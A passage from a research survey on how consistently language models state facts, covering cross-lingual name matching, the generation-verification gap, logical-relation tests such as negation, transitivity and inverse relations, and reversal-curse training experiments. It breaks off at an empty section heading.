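One proposed cause is a failure to match names across languages. On this account, a model asked in Japanese for the capital of France has to map the Japanese name for France to an internal representation that its languages share, find the capital there, and convert the result back into Japanese. If either conversion fails, the answer will be wrong even though the fact is in the weights. PolyFact reports a failure to convert back in OLMo, which ranked "London" high inside the network but did not produce "Londres" in Spanish.

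Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 models in 17 languages. They asked each model to translate the subjects and objects of 2,619 facts, and separately asked it for the facts. Their consistency score is the number of facts a model gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one. Across 136 language pairs, the correlation between this score and the ability to translate subjects was above 0.7 in every model.

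The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because a model trained on more Hebrew will probably be better both at Hebrew names and at answering in Hebrew. Results for individual facts are more informative, and they suggest that matching names is nearly necessary for getting a fact right in both languages, but far from sufficient. When a model could translate neither name in either direction, it got the fact right in both languages less than 10% of the time. Such cases are rare in the better models. Gemma 3 12B could translate at least one of the names in more than 99% of cases, but it still got only 64% of facts right in both languages.

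The best evidence that names cause part of the inconsistency comes from experiments that change only the name. Liu and colleagues added the subject's English name in brackets after the original and left the rest of the question alone. Consistency rose in all 12 models, from 78% to 83% in Gemma 3 12B and from 39% to 55% in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) kept the sentence in English and replaced only the subject's name with its equivalent in one of 52 other languages. The models' completions changed, in most types of model particularly when the name was in a different script, and larger models were not much more consistent. Sentences that mix two scripts are unusual, which could account for some of this, but the two experiments together still make a good case.

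### Producing an answer and judging one

Researchers can ask a model to generate an answer ("What is the capital of France?") or to verify one ("Is Paris the capital of France?"). Models are often better at verifying, and the difference is called the generation-verification gap, or generator-validator gap. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) starts from the simplest measure of consistency, which is how often a model says yes when asked whether its own answer is correct. A model that always says yes would score 100%, so later measures correct for this in different ways.

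Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, use this correction:

verification score = (1 − α) × P(accepts a right answer) + α × P(rejects a wrong answer)

corrected score = verification score − max(α, 1 − α)

Here α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. If 10% are wrong, a model that always says yes scores 90% before correction and zero after it. In the experiments, α is one half.

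Researchers invented 150 facts, such as a drug called Hoibalbali that cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on ten sentences about each. All the models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level.

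The team also rewrote the training sentences to give a new answer and trained the models further. The models then produced the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked to verify each answer, they accepted both. Accepting both is a contradiction only if the relation allows just one answer, and a disease can have two cures. None of the new sentences stated that the old answer was false, and most real updates also reach a model without such a statement.

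Larger commercial models show slight signs of the same behavior. Only one song holds each position in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week, so the relation is single-valued. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, flagship models of early 2026, were more likely to reject a random wrong song from the top ten than a wrong song that had held the position a week earlier or later.

The gap between generating and verifying an answer depends heavily on how much text covers the fact. Davidson and colleagues asked models about stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could do neither task when coverage was thin and both when it was plentiful, and the gap appeared at levels of coverage in between. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. More reasoning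 did not meaningfully change how often the models produced right answers.

### Correcting for chance

The raw gap in the basketball example is 34 points, since 80% and 88% average 84%. That exaggerates it. A model that guesses yes or no will be right half the time, whereas hardly any guess at an exact score will be right. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, rescale agreement so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1:

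adjusted agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula converts GPT-5.4's verification score to (0.84 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.68. Its generation score is 0.50, so the gap shrinks to about 18 points, which is still substantial.

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested concepts, such as Bayes' rule or drug interactions, and excluded one-off facts. In each of 3,951 test instances, covering ten models and 491 concepts, a model produced something with a stated property and then judged whether its own output had that property. Adjusted agreement was 0.89 when the task was to give a valid example of a concept, 0.60 when it was to list several, and −0.08, slightly worse than chance, when it was to justify a correct answer incompletely. In one instance, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line at a soccer stadium as an example, listed its attributes, and then answered that it did not have all of them.

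Some of the disagreement is random. When the researchers reran 200 instances five times each, 92% of runs on average matched the most common outcome. Their correction also assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge answers yes or no with equal probability. A model biased towards "yes" will score well on any test where "yes" counts as agreement, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this bias from consistency. Davidson's use of equal numbers of right and wrong candidates controls for the bias better.

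This tendency may also help explain the most surprising result, which is that the more self-consistent models reproduced more mistakes from a set that doctors had confirmed. A model that accepts whatever it is shown would both appear self-consistent and reproduce those mistakes. The result comes from comparing only ten models, and within a single model, consistency did not predict which concepts were vulnerable.

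### Two sets of beliefs from the same weights

Suppose someone wants a knowledge graph of 100 basketball games from 2013. At the rates above, asking GPT-5.4 for each score would give about 50 right scores. Showing it the right score and one wrong score for each game, and keeping every score it accepts, would give about 80 right scores and 12 wrong ones. Both are reasonable ways to test a model's relational knowledge, but they produce different graphs from the same weights. The choice of language can similarly change an extracted graph.

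The graphs differ in accuracy and in which contradictions they can show. Asking for one score per game hides any case where the model would accept two different scores for the same game. Verification can expose these cases, but the number it finds depends on the list of candidate scores. With ten wrong candidates per game instead of one, and the same error rate, the model would accept about 120 wrong scores. Researchers could therefore report that the same model contradicts itself rarely or constantly, depending on the form of the question and the candidates they chose.

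### Whether the disagreement means conflicting facts

Verification may be an easier task with its own pattern of errors, much as people can recognize names they can't recall. If so, the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model stores conflicting facts. Davidson and colleagues add that judging a statement requires a choice between two words, while answering a question requires the right sequence of words out of everything the model could write.

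Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, show why even an ideal model would score the same answer differently when generating it than when judging whether it is correct. A model asked to name a noble gas has to divide its probability among seven, and it will name helium far more often than oganesson. But it should say yes when asked whether each of them is a noble gas. The same goes for "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing but are not equally common.

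Their correction compares how likely an answer is when the prompt asks for a right answer with how likely it is when the prompt asks for a wrong one:

adjusted score = log P(answer | asked for a right one) − log P(answer | asked for a wrong one)

Suppose helium has a probability of 40% when the prompt asks for a right answer and 0.4% when it asks for a wrong one, while oganesson has 1% and 0.01%. Both ratios are 100, so the two answers get the same score even though one word is much more common. The derivation assumes a rational agent with coherent beliefs, which Rodriguez and colleagues say language models are not, and it assumes that an answer's frequency has the same effect under both prompts. It still shows that an agent can firmly believe an answer and be unlikely to say it.

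This reply explains many cases. If a model can't name Durand's birthplace but accepts Lyon, its answers are incomplete but don't conflict. The reply can also explain a model that names Marseille and accepts Lyon. Suppose the model gives Marseille a probability of 50% and Lyon 45%. It will name Marseille more often, and if it says yes to anything reasonably likely, it will accept both. A single set of probabilities explains these answers, without two conflicting records of where Durand was born. A model that names Marseille and then rejects it is harder to explain this way, unless random sampling or the wording of the second question caused the difference.

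For someone who needs a graph, the reply is less comforting, because probabilities of 50% and 45% don't settle which birthplace to include.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare measurement of how much disagreement between languages arises after the network has computed the answer. Eight models judged the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. The score is the chance that a model rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Llama-3B scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, yet a truth probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's activations, scored 0.871 on the Arabic claims. Shifting and rotating the Arabic activations to line up with the English ones raised the model's own Arabic score to 0.841 without changing any weights.

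Arabic on Llama-3B is an extreme case. The average gap between English and the other languages was 0.046, of which the team attributes 0.021 to verdicts that don't reflect what the network has encoded. The other 0.026 (the parts are rounded) reflects weaker information inside the network about the claims. This shortage of knowledge in those languages can occur without the model treating a claim as true in English and false in Arabic.

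## Tests of logical relations between facts

A model can give the same birthplace for a person in every wording and language and still contradict itself about a related fact. Researchers test for this by asking different questions whose answers are linked by a logical rule, then checking whether the answers can all be true at once.

The usual score is the share of applicable rules that a model breaks. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers compute it for rules of the form "if p, then q". A rule applies only when the model accepts p, and the model breaks it by rejecting q. A model that rejects every p breaks no rules, so the score means little without an accuracy figure.

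### Negation

For any statement p, exactly one of p and not-p is true. Cheng and colleagues report that Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?" These answers may not contradict each other, because English speakers also use the second question to invite agreement.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, avoided this problem by asking for a name instead of a yes or no. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be correct. The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, averaged over several datasets. The table shows results for four of these models on two sets of factual questions.

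| Model | Same answer despite "not", PopQA | Same answer despite "not", RippleEdits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 57% | 87% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 32% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34% | 49% |

When the models changed their answer, they nearly always named something of the right type, such as another city. They repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. One would expect the opposite if they used their knowledge of the capital to rule Madrid out.

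Taken literally, a model that answers "Madrid" to both "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" has contradicted itself. But people rarely ask the second question, and someone who saw it might take the "not" for a typing error. A model tuned to be helpful could do the same, especially when it is sure of the answer to the first question. Yoon and colleagues filtered out ungrammatical and ambiguous questions, but the remaining ones may still be unnatural. If the model still says yes when asked whether Madrid is the capital, it probably misread the negated question and its beliefs about Spain are intact.

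### Symmetry and parts of wholes

If a relation is symmetric, as "shares a border with" is, a model should give the same answer to "Does Spain border Portugal?" and "Does Portugal border Spain?" Few recent studies seem to test this by asking models such questions, though symmetry also matters when researchers extract whole knowledge graphs from them.

Antisymmetry is the opposite requirement, that the relation never holds in both directions between two different things. A wheel is part of a car, so the car is not part of the wheel. Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, tested this on GPT-4 and two small Llama 2 models, all from 2023. They asked whether x is part of y and, if the model got that right, whether y is part of x. They counted a model as knowing the pair only if it answered both correctly. GPT-4 met this standard for 69% of pairs from ConceptNet,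 a graph of everyday knowledge, when they were phrased as questions and 66% when they were phrased as statements. The Llama models did about as well as guessing, or much worse.

GPT-4 did far better when it could choose the parts itself. It listed 11,627 parts for 847 objects, and of the roughly 4,000 that the researchers checked by hand, 97.5% were right. Yet when they asked it about the parts it had listed, it passed the two-way test for only 81%. GPT-4 was thus better at producing parts than at judging them, whereas GPT-5.4 in the basketball example was better at judging a score than at producing one. A request to list some parts lets the model give the ones it is most likely to get right, but a basketball game has only one right score. The two-way test also requires two correct judgments for each part.

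### Inverse relations

A fair way to test the inverse rule is to ask a model two yes-or-no questions, such as "Is Mary Tom's parent?" and "Is Tom Mary's child?" The reversal curse, in which a model trained on a fact in one direction can't recall it in the other, has to be tested with training experiments. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) studied the easier task of identifying the direction of a relation in a sentence given to the model, in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*.

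One test sentence says that Niels Bohr arrived with his son Aage. The model has to give the relation "from Aage to Niels Bohr", choosing among "child", "father" and an unrelated option, and then the relation from Niels Bohr to Aage. The researchers ran five small open models on 5,457 such sentences from two sources, FewRel and TekGen. They used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false answers and runs from 0 to 100. On FewRel, the models averaged 35 in one direction and 54 in the other. On TekGen, they averaged 56 and 55, a difference well within chance.

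These scores probably reflect the questions more than the models. Aage is the child of Niels, so the answer key gives "child" as the relation from Aage to Niels. But some versions of the prompt use Wikidata's definition of "child", in which the object is the subject's child. Under that definition, the relation from Aage to Niels is "father", so a model that followed it would be marked wrong. Without definitions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.9 and 2.7 on FewRel, far below chance for three options, which suggests a problem with how it answered. With definitions, its score in the second direction rose to 70, then fell to 14 when the researchers replaced the familiar names with invented ones. The names shouldn't matter, since the sentence contains the answer, but the replacement may have produced some odd sentences, such as one in which a "father" has a woman's name.

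### Transitivity and the inconsistency score

The relation "born before" is transitive, so if Ann was born before Ben and Ben before Cara, then Ann was born before Cara. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) turns this rule into a score that works on any list of things with an order, even when the true order is unknown.

Suppose a model says that Ann was born before Ben, Ben before Cara, and Cara before Ann. Draw each answer as an arrow from the earlier person to the later one. The three arrows form a cycle, and no way of lining up the three people lets every arrow point forward. In the order Ann, Ben, Cara, only the arrow from Cara to Ann points backward. Removing that one arrow ends the cycle, and what is left can all be true. The score divides the number of arrows that have to go by the number of pairs:

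inconsistency = backward arrows / (N(N − 1)/2)

With three people there are three pairs, so having to remove one arrow to break a cycle gives a score of 1/3, or 33%. Lin and colleagues, however, asked about every pair in both orders, for example whether Ann came before or after Ben and, separately, whether Ben came before or after Ann. If the model's two answers agree for every pair, each arrow in the cycle appears twice, so two arrows must be removed and the score is 67%. Lin and colleagues evidently count repeated arrows separately, because one of their tables includes scores above 100%, which would otherwise be impossible.

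Asking in both orders also exposes a simpler contradiction that requires only two people. If the model answers "before" both when asked whether Ann comes before or after Ben and when asked whether Ben comes before or after Ann, one answer must be wrong in any ordering. The two answers violate the inverse rule that if Ann comes before Ben, then Ben comes after Ann.

The team tested 12 models on 20 artworks from 2000 to 2009, 20 earlier historical figures, many of them medieval, and 20 recent ones. They also asked about the relative positions of US cities and states. All the prompts told the model to analyze the dates or positions step by step before answering. These are some of the results, where lower is better:

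| Model | Artworks | Earlier figures | Recent figures | US states, east–west | US states, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 88.2% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 56.4% | 83.7% | 64.4% | 89.7% | 68.5% |

Twenty items make 190 pairs, so GPT-4o's 4.2% on artworks amounts to eight bad arrows out of a possible 380 (two per pair). The small models did much worse, and the larger ones among them weren't consistently better.

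### What a very high score means

A model that always answers "before" contradicts itself on every pair and scores 100%. A model that flips a coin for each question scores somewhat less. It affirms both orders for half of the pairs, which adds 50 percentage points to its score. For the other half, its two answers agree with each other, but many of them conflict with any single ordering of the items. If the items are sorted by the number of arrows that point to each, as Lin and colleagues do, a rough calculation gives a total of about 82% for 20 items and 89% for 51.

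Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V2-16B both had inconsistency scores of 82% on the east–west order of 20 cities, and scores of 88% and 90% respectively on that of 51 states. Their answers were about as consistent as coin flips. Most of the score probably comes from pairs for which the model affirmed both orders, and the rest from long cycles. Lin and colleagues also read through answers and found that some models favored "before" over "after", and that some analyzed the two items in reverse order but did not reverse the answer to match the question.

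Lin and colleagues blame many of the east–west errors on negative numbers. Longitudes in the United States are negative when written as degrees east, and models often make mistakes when comparing numbers like −82 and −91. Llama-3-8B's much better score on north–south order fits this explanation. But a model that made the mistake every time would map the country as a mirror image, with Maine in the far west. That map would be perfectly consistent despite being wrong everywhere, so its score would be zero. The mistake raises the score only if the model makes it some of the time, for instance depending on which place the question names first.

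### Graph fixing

The same arrows can be used to build the most plausible consistent order from a model's answers. Lin and colleagues do it in four steps:

1. Draw all the arrows.
2. Find each group of items in which the arrows lead from every member to every other member and back. Every cycle lies inside such a group.
3. Put the groups in order, and rank the items within each group by their number of incoming arrows.
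4. Turn round every arrow that still points backward.

Finding the smallest set of arrows to change is NP-complete, which means no known method does it quickly for every large graph. The ranking in step 3 is an approximation, so the published scores are upper bounds.

As a check, the team started from a consistent order instead, giving each item a position on a line and moving the items gradually to fit the answers. The penalty for an answer that i comes before j is max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ), where xᵢ and xⱼ are the items' positions. It is zero once j is at least one unit further along the line than i. Across models, scores from this method correlated at 0.98 with scores from the arrows.

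For GPT-4o, the repaired answers about US states produced a map close to the real one, with some states slightly out of place. The map from Qwen2-7B, a small model, looked nearly random. Graph fixing removes contradictions, but it recovers the truth only if most of the original answers were right. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by reversing a random share of the true relations between states. Their second method restored the order almost completely when the share was small, and its error grew roughly in proportion to the share up to about 30%.

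In a further trial, the procedure could look up a few true answers and infer others from them. This corrected GPT-4o's east–west order of the states after 14 lookups and 3 inferences, leaving the model's answers for the other 1,258 pairs unchanged. Correcting the north–south order took 22 lookups.

### Implication and chains of relations

Many tests of implication use categories instead of pairs of relations such as "mother of" and "parent of". Cheng and colleagues report that the model Macaw answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test of this kind on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, counting only cases where the model answered that both premises were true. Bigger models were not reliably more coherent, and the best result came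 from Claude-instant-1.2, an early and fairly small model.

Tests like this depend on rules that have no exceptions. A model that accepts that birds fly and that a penguin is a bird, but denies that penguins fly, has made no mistake. Transitivity is also open to dispute for "part of". A branch is part of a tree and a tree is part of a forest, but Proietti and Lenci explain that many linguists would not call the branch part of the forest, because a tree belongs to a forest as a member, not a component. Proietti and Lenci left transitivity out of their test for this reason. Anyone who applies the rule to every use of "part of" will count some sensible answers as contradictions.

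Chains of different relations are safer to test when the definitions determine the result, as when a mother's sister is an aunt. Lin and colleagues gave each model ten facts about an invented family of 11 people across four generations, then asked how pairs of them were related. The inconsistency rate was 2.0% for o4-mini, 9.8% for DeepSeek-R1, 13.7% for GPT-4o and 68.6% for Llama-3-8B. Most errors involved in-laws or someone's sex. For example, DeepSeek-R1's answers made one person both a great-grandfather and a grandmother.

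### Exclusion

Except in cases of incest, nobody is both Tom's mother and his sister, so a model should not affirm both relations for the same person. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested a similar rule in models trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. Under this rule, a model should not rate the same next word as plausible after two contexts that cannot both be true. For example, "alcohol" is plausible after "When driving, it is not safe to drink", so it should be implausible when "not" is removed.

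Richardson and colleagues derive the score from the model's word probabilities, with two corrections. One is needed because even a good next word can have a tiny probability if many others would also fit. In one small model, "airplane" had a probability of 0.55% after "A computer is not an" and 0.003% after "A computer is an". The 0.55% is low because there are countless things that a computer is not. They therefore scale the probabilities up according to how many continuations are plausible.

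The other correction is for chance, because some rules are easy to satisfy by accident. Like Mancoridis and Hitzig's adjusted agreement, it rescales the score so that chance performance is 0 and perfect performance is 1.

Two statements can be true or false in four combinations, and an exclusion rule ("not both") forbids only one, so random answers satisfy it 75% of the time. After correcting for chance, a model that satisfies the rule with 90% probability scores (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.6. If the rule is that two statements must agree, random answers satisfy it 50% of the time, and the same 90% gives a score of 0.8. Without the correction, models would appear to follow exclusion rules best.

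The models did poorly on tests of negation, exclusion and agreement, and on some rules the larger models did worse than the smaller ones. This may be partly because these models predict what people write. People rarely write that a computer is not an airplane, so a model can assign that sentence a low probability without treating it as false.

### Combining facts with "and", "or" and "not"

*Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's verdict on a combined statement follows from its verdicts on the parts. A model that accepts "Paris is the capital of France" and rejects "Rome is the capital of Spain" should reject the two statements joined by "and" but accept them joined by "or". The facts came from knowledge graphs, and the researchers put relevant ones in the prompt, so the task depends more on reading and logic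 than on memory.

The models were often inconsistent on complex combinations of facts. Fine-tuning them on such questions, with the facts supplied, raised consistency by 14% on average. This is useful for fact-checking against a trusted knowledge graph, but it doesn't show that the models became more consistent about facts they have to recall.

To negate a statement, the researchers replaced the true object with a false one instead of adding "not". This avoids the odd phrasing of Yoon and colleagues' questions, but the two statements are no longer exact opposites. Someone who doesn't know where Durand was born may decline to accept either Lyon or Marseille without contradicting themselves.

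### Whether related knowledge makes an answer stable

The tests so far look for contradictory answers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, instead asked whether a right answer is more robust when the model also gets related questions right. They call their measure neighbor-consistency belief. For each of 2,000 facts, a language model drafted related questions about the person or thing in the answer, and the researchers screened them and kept about eight. Some questions concern facts that the answer presupposes or implies, and others only share its topic.

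The score multiplies the model's success rate on the main question by the geometric mean of its success rates on the m related ones:

score = P(main) × (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₘ)^(1/m)

Suppose a model always gets the main question right, gets three related questions right 90% of the time, and gets a fourth right 10% of the time. The ordinary average for the four related questions is 0.70, but the geometric mean is 0.52 because the low score pulls it down more. If the model never got the fourth question right, the geometric mean would be zero.

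Xu and colleagues then used misleading prompts to test the model on questions it had answered correctly in all 30 tries. In some prompts, other speakers agreed on a wrong answer. In others, they only discussed the wrong answer, for example by stating true facts about Leibniz before a question whose answer was Newton. Other prompts attributed misleading material to sources ranging from friends to academic papers.

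In the tests with other speakers, accuracy across the four models fell by 23% to 29% for the third of facts with the lowest scores, and by 11% to 19% for the third with the highest. All these facts had looked equally secure when the researchers simply repeated the question, so the score adds information. The gap between the two groups did not clearly shrink in larger versions of one model.

The score counts correct answers rather than measuring logical consistency, so a model whose answers about Newton were all wrong but consistent with one another would score zero. The score may mostly reflect how much text about the subject was in the model's training data. In that case, correct related answers would indicate that a fact is firmly stored but would not be what made it so.

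A training experiment in the same paper doesn't settle this. The team took 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B had got wrong, taught them to the model, and trained it to give the same answer whether or not other text came before the question. It was then right 61% of the time under pressure, compared with 33% for the best of the simpler training methods. The model learned to ignore distractions, but the result doesn't show whether it also learned the surrounding facts.

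### Missing knowledge, faulty reasoning and awkward questions

Contradictory answers about two birth dates can result from a date the model hasn't learned, an error in comparing the dates or an error in interpreting the question. Lin and colleagues' map tests help separate the first two causes because some of the prompts include all the necessary information. The researchers invented 20 places and described them in three ways. One prompt gave each place's coordinates, another gave distances from a central place, and a third gave only the steps from each place to the next, so comparing distant places required adding many steps.

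| Model | Coordinates | Distances from the center | Chain of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% / 0% | 4.7% / 3.7% | 72.7% / 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 26.7% / 26.2% |
| o1-mini | 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.5% / 0% | 6.3% / 6.3% |
| o4-mini | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 3.2% |

Each cell gives the east–west figure, then the north–south one. The test requires no knowledge of the world, so GPT-4o's collapse on the chain is a failure of reasoning. The other three models, which are specially trained to reason at length before they answer, do far better, although GPT-4o was also told to work step by step.

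On real dates, however, GPT-4o was more consistent than o1-mini on all three sets. Its inconsistency was 4% on artworks, against 22% for o1-mini, and 14% on earlier figures, against 37%. This is probably because the "mini" models are small and store fewer dates. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 make a better comparison, since R1 is a version of V3 with added training in reasoning. R1 had roughly half V3's inconsistency, with 3.7% against 8.4% on artworks and 9.5% against 18.5% on earlier figures.

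Reasoning helps with dates because numbers have a fixed order. If a model writes down each person's birth year and then compares the years, its answers can't form a cycle, provided it recalls the same year for a person every time and compares correctly. The remaining contradictions must come from comparison errors or from years that change between questions, and Lin and colleagues found both. When a model isn't sure of a year, it may recall 1110 in one answer and 1130 in the next.

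A language model can know facts and still compare them inconsistently. Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the latitudes and longitudes of US states, and the share it could state correctly rose from 27% to 96%. Its inconsistency on questions about which state lies further north or east stayed at 33%.

Reasoning models also seem better at noticing contradictions in what someone else has written. When given a set of contradictory directions and allowed to answer "inconsistent", o4-mini did so 99% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58% and GPT-4o 15%.

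These models are from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones still fail on some purely logical questions. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 350 families of logic problems, each with several equivalent phrasings. Without worked examples, GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86% of the families about basic propositional logic, 84% of those about conditional fallacies and 50% of those with nested negations, such as "it is not the case that X is not Y". The paper calls the effect of step-by-step prompting minimal, but also reports that reasoning helped mainly with nested negation and conditional fallacies and introduced a new kind of failure with quantifiers (words like "all" and "some").

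Reasoning does not always help under pressure either. In Xu and colleagues' tests with other speakers, telling Qwen2.5-32B to think step by step increased its drop on low-scoring facts from 26% to 32%. Asking a model to reconsider its answer in a second turn was more dependable, and cut Qwen3-30B's drop on such facts from 29% to 16%.

None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, which routinely reason at length. These models probably make few mistakes when comparing two dates they have just written down. Reasoning helps less when a model is unsure of the dates themselves. Researchers usually ask each question in a separate conversation, so a model that guesses a medieval poet's birth year can't see its earlier guess.

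## Training experiments: which implied facts a model learns

If a model can name Mary as Tom's mother but can't name a child of Mary, testing it with questions can't show why. Its training data may have described the pair only in sentences that begin with Tom, or the data may also have included sentences that begin with Mary, and the model retained only one kind. Training experiments remove this uncertainty because researchers invent the facts and control their wording in the training data. They then test the model on other facts that follow from the invented ones.

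### The reversal curse

The best-known failure of this kind is named after *The Reversal Curse*, in which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on facts about invented people. GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and each description was meant to fit only one person. The name always came before the description in one group of 30 facts and after it in another group of 30. A third group appeared in both orders so that the models could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases for each order used.

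The team trained GPT-3 models on these sentences and then asked about the first two groups in new wordings. These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

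A model that scores zero could still have partly learned the fact, since the right name might have become more likely without becoming the most likely. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training text. They found no significant difference in 12 training runs across four model sizes. Using a larger set of 40,000 documents didn't help either, and Llama models failed in the same way.

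However, when the prompt contained a fact and three worked examples, the GPT-3 models, even the smallest with 350 million parameters, reversed the fact 97% to 100% of the time. The failure therefore concerns facts stored in the weights.

Berglund and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary knowledge by asking GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. For each pair, they then gave it the parent's name and asked for a child. They asked ten times, to allow for siblings, and counted the pair as a success if GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once. It succeeded for only 33% of the pairs. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Tom Cruise as her son.

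This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because the researchers didn't know what text GPT-4 was trained on. GPT-4's training may also have made it less likely to discuss private individuals. Berglund and colleagues checked this with Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and found that they too were much better at naming the parent. This is probably because most text about Mary Lee Pfeiffer mentions her son first. A model that reasons before answering could recall the fact in the direction it learned and then reverse it, but it would first have to come up with Tom Cruise's name.

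### Why the training works in one direction

When a model trains on a sentence of the form "A R B", such as "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", next-word prediction increases this sum:

log P(A) + log P(R | A) + log P(B | A, R)

When a model trains on "A is B", no term in the training loss contains the probability of A after B. The update may change the network's representation of A so that it carries information about B. Berglund and colleagues point out that it would make sense to change the representation of B as well, but the update depends only on how well the network predicts B from A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier proof that, in a simplified one-layer network, training on "A is B" brings the probability of B after A close to 100%, while the probability of A after B stays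 no better than chance.

Early remedies changed how models were trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which was trained partly by filling in blanks. On one of the tests with invented people, GLM answered about 80% of the reversed questions correctly and Llama answered none. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forward and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. But the method supplies the missing direction during training, so the result doesn't show that a model can infer one direction from the other.

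### Word order or the meaning of the relation

A model that fails to reverse a fact may not have learned that "son of" is the inverse of "father of", or it may have learned this but be unable to retrieve the first name from the second. Suppose it was trained on "Paul is the father of Tom." Answering "Who is the son of Paul?" requires the inverse rule but keeps the names in the order the model learned. Answering "Who is the father of Tom?" doesn't require the rule, but the model has to retrieve "Paul" from "Tom".

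In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on generated text about invented families. The text stated each relation in both directions for some families and in only one direction for 500 others. With suitable amounts of training, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions like "Who is the son of Paul?" about these 500 families. They did far worse when the question reversed the order of the names.

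Two further comparisons support the view that word order causes the gap. Symmetric relations such as "friend of" showed the same gap, even though they have no separate inverse to understand. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which appeared in both orders in the training text.

Models needed a lot of varied text to learn the inverse rule well enough to apply it to new names. Zhu and colleagues tested this by stating a fact about unfamiliar people in the prompt and having the model complete the inverse statement. With 10,000 training families, accuracy was 95% when the text described each family in ten ways but 13.5% when it described each in only one. An ordinary pretrained GPT-2 scored 6% before further training on 50,000 families and 99% after. The rule that a father's father is a grandfather was harder to learn, with accuracy near zero at 50,000 families and 48% at 100,000.

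GPT-2's 6% is far below the near-perfect reversals that Berglund and colleagues got by prompting, perhaps because the tasks differed. Berglund and colleagues included worked examples in their prompts, and the model only had to swap a name and a description, whereas GPT-2 had to replace "father" with "son".

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could answer some of the questions by shallow matching when the fact is in the prompt. Shallow matching may also work for stored facts, since a model could answer "Who is the son of Paul?" by recalling whichever relative's name followed Paul's. They didn't test whether word order explains the failures of pretrained models. The experiment shows that a model can apply an inverse rule and still fail when the names change places, but it doesn't show how often that happens in commercial models.

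### The Identity Bridge

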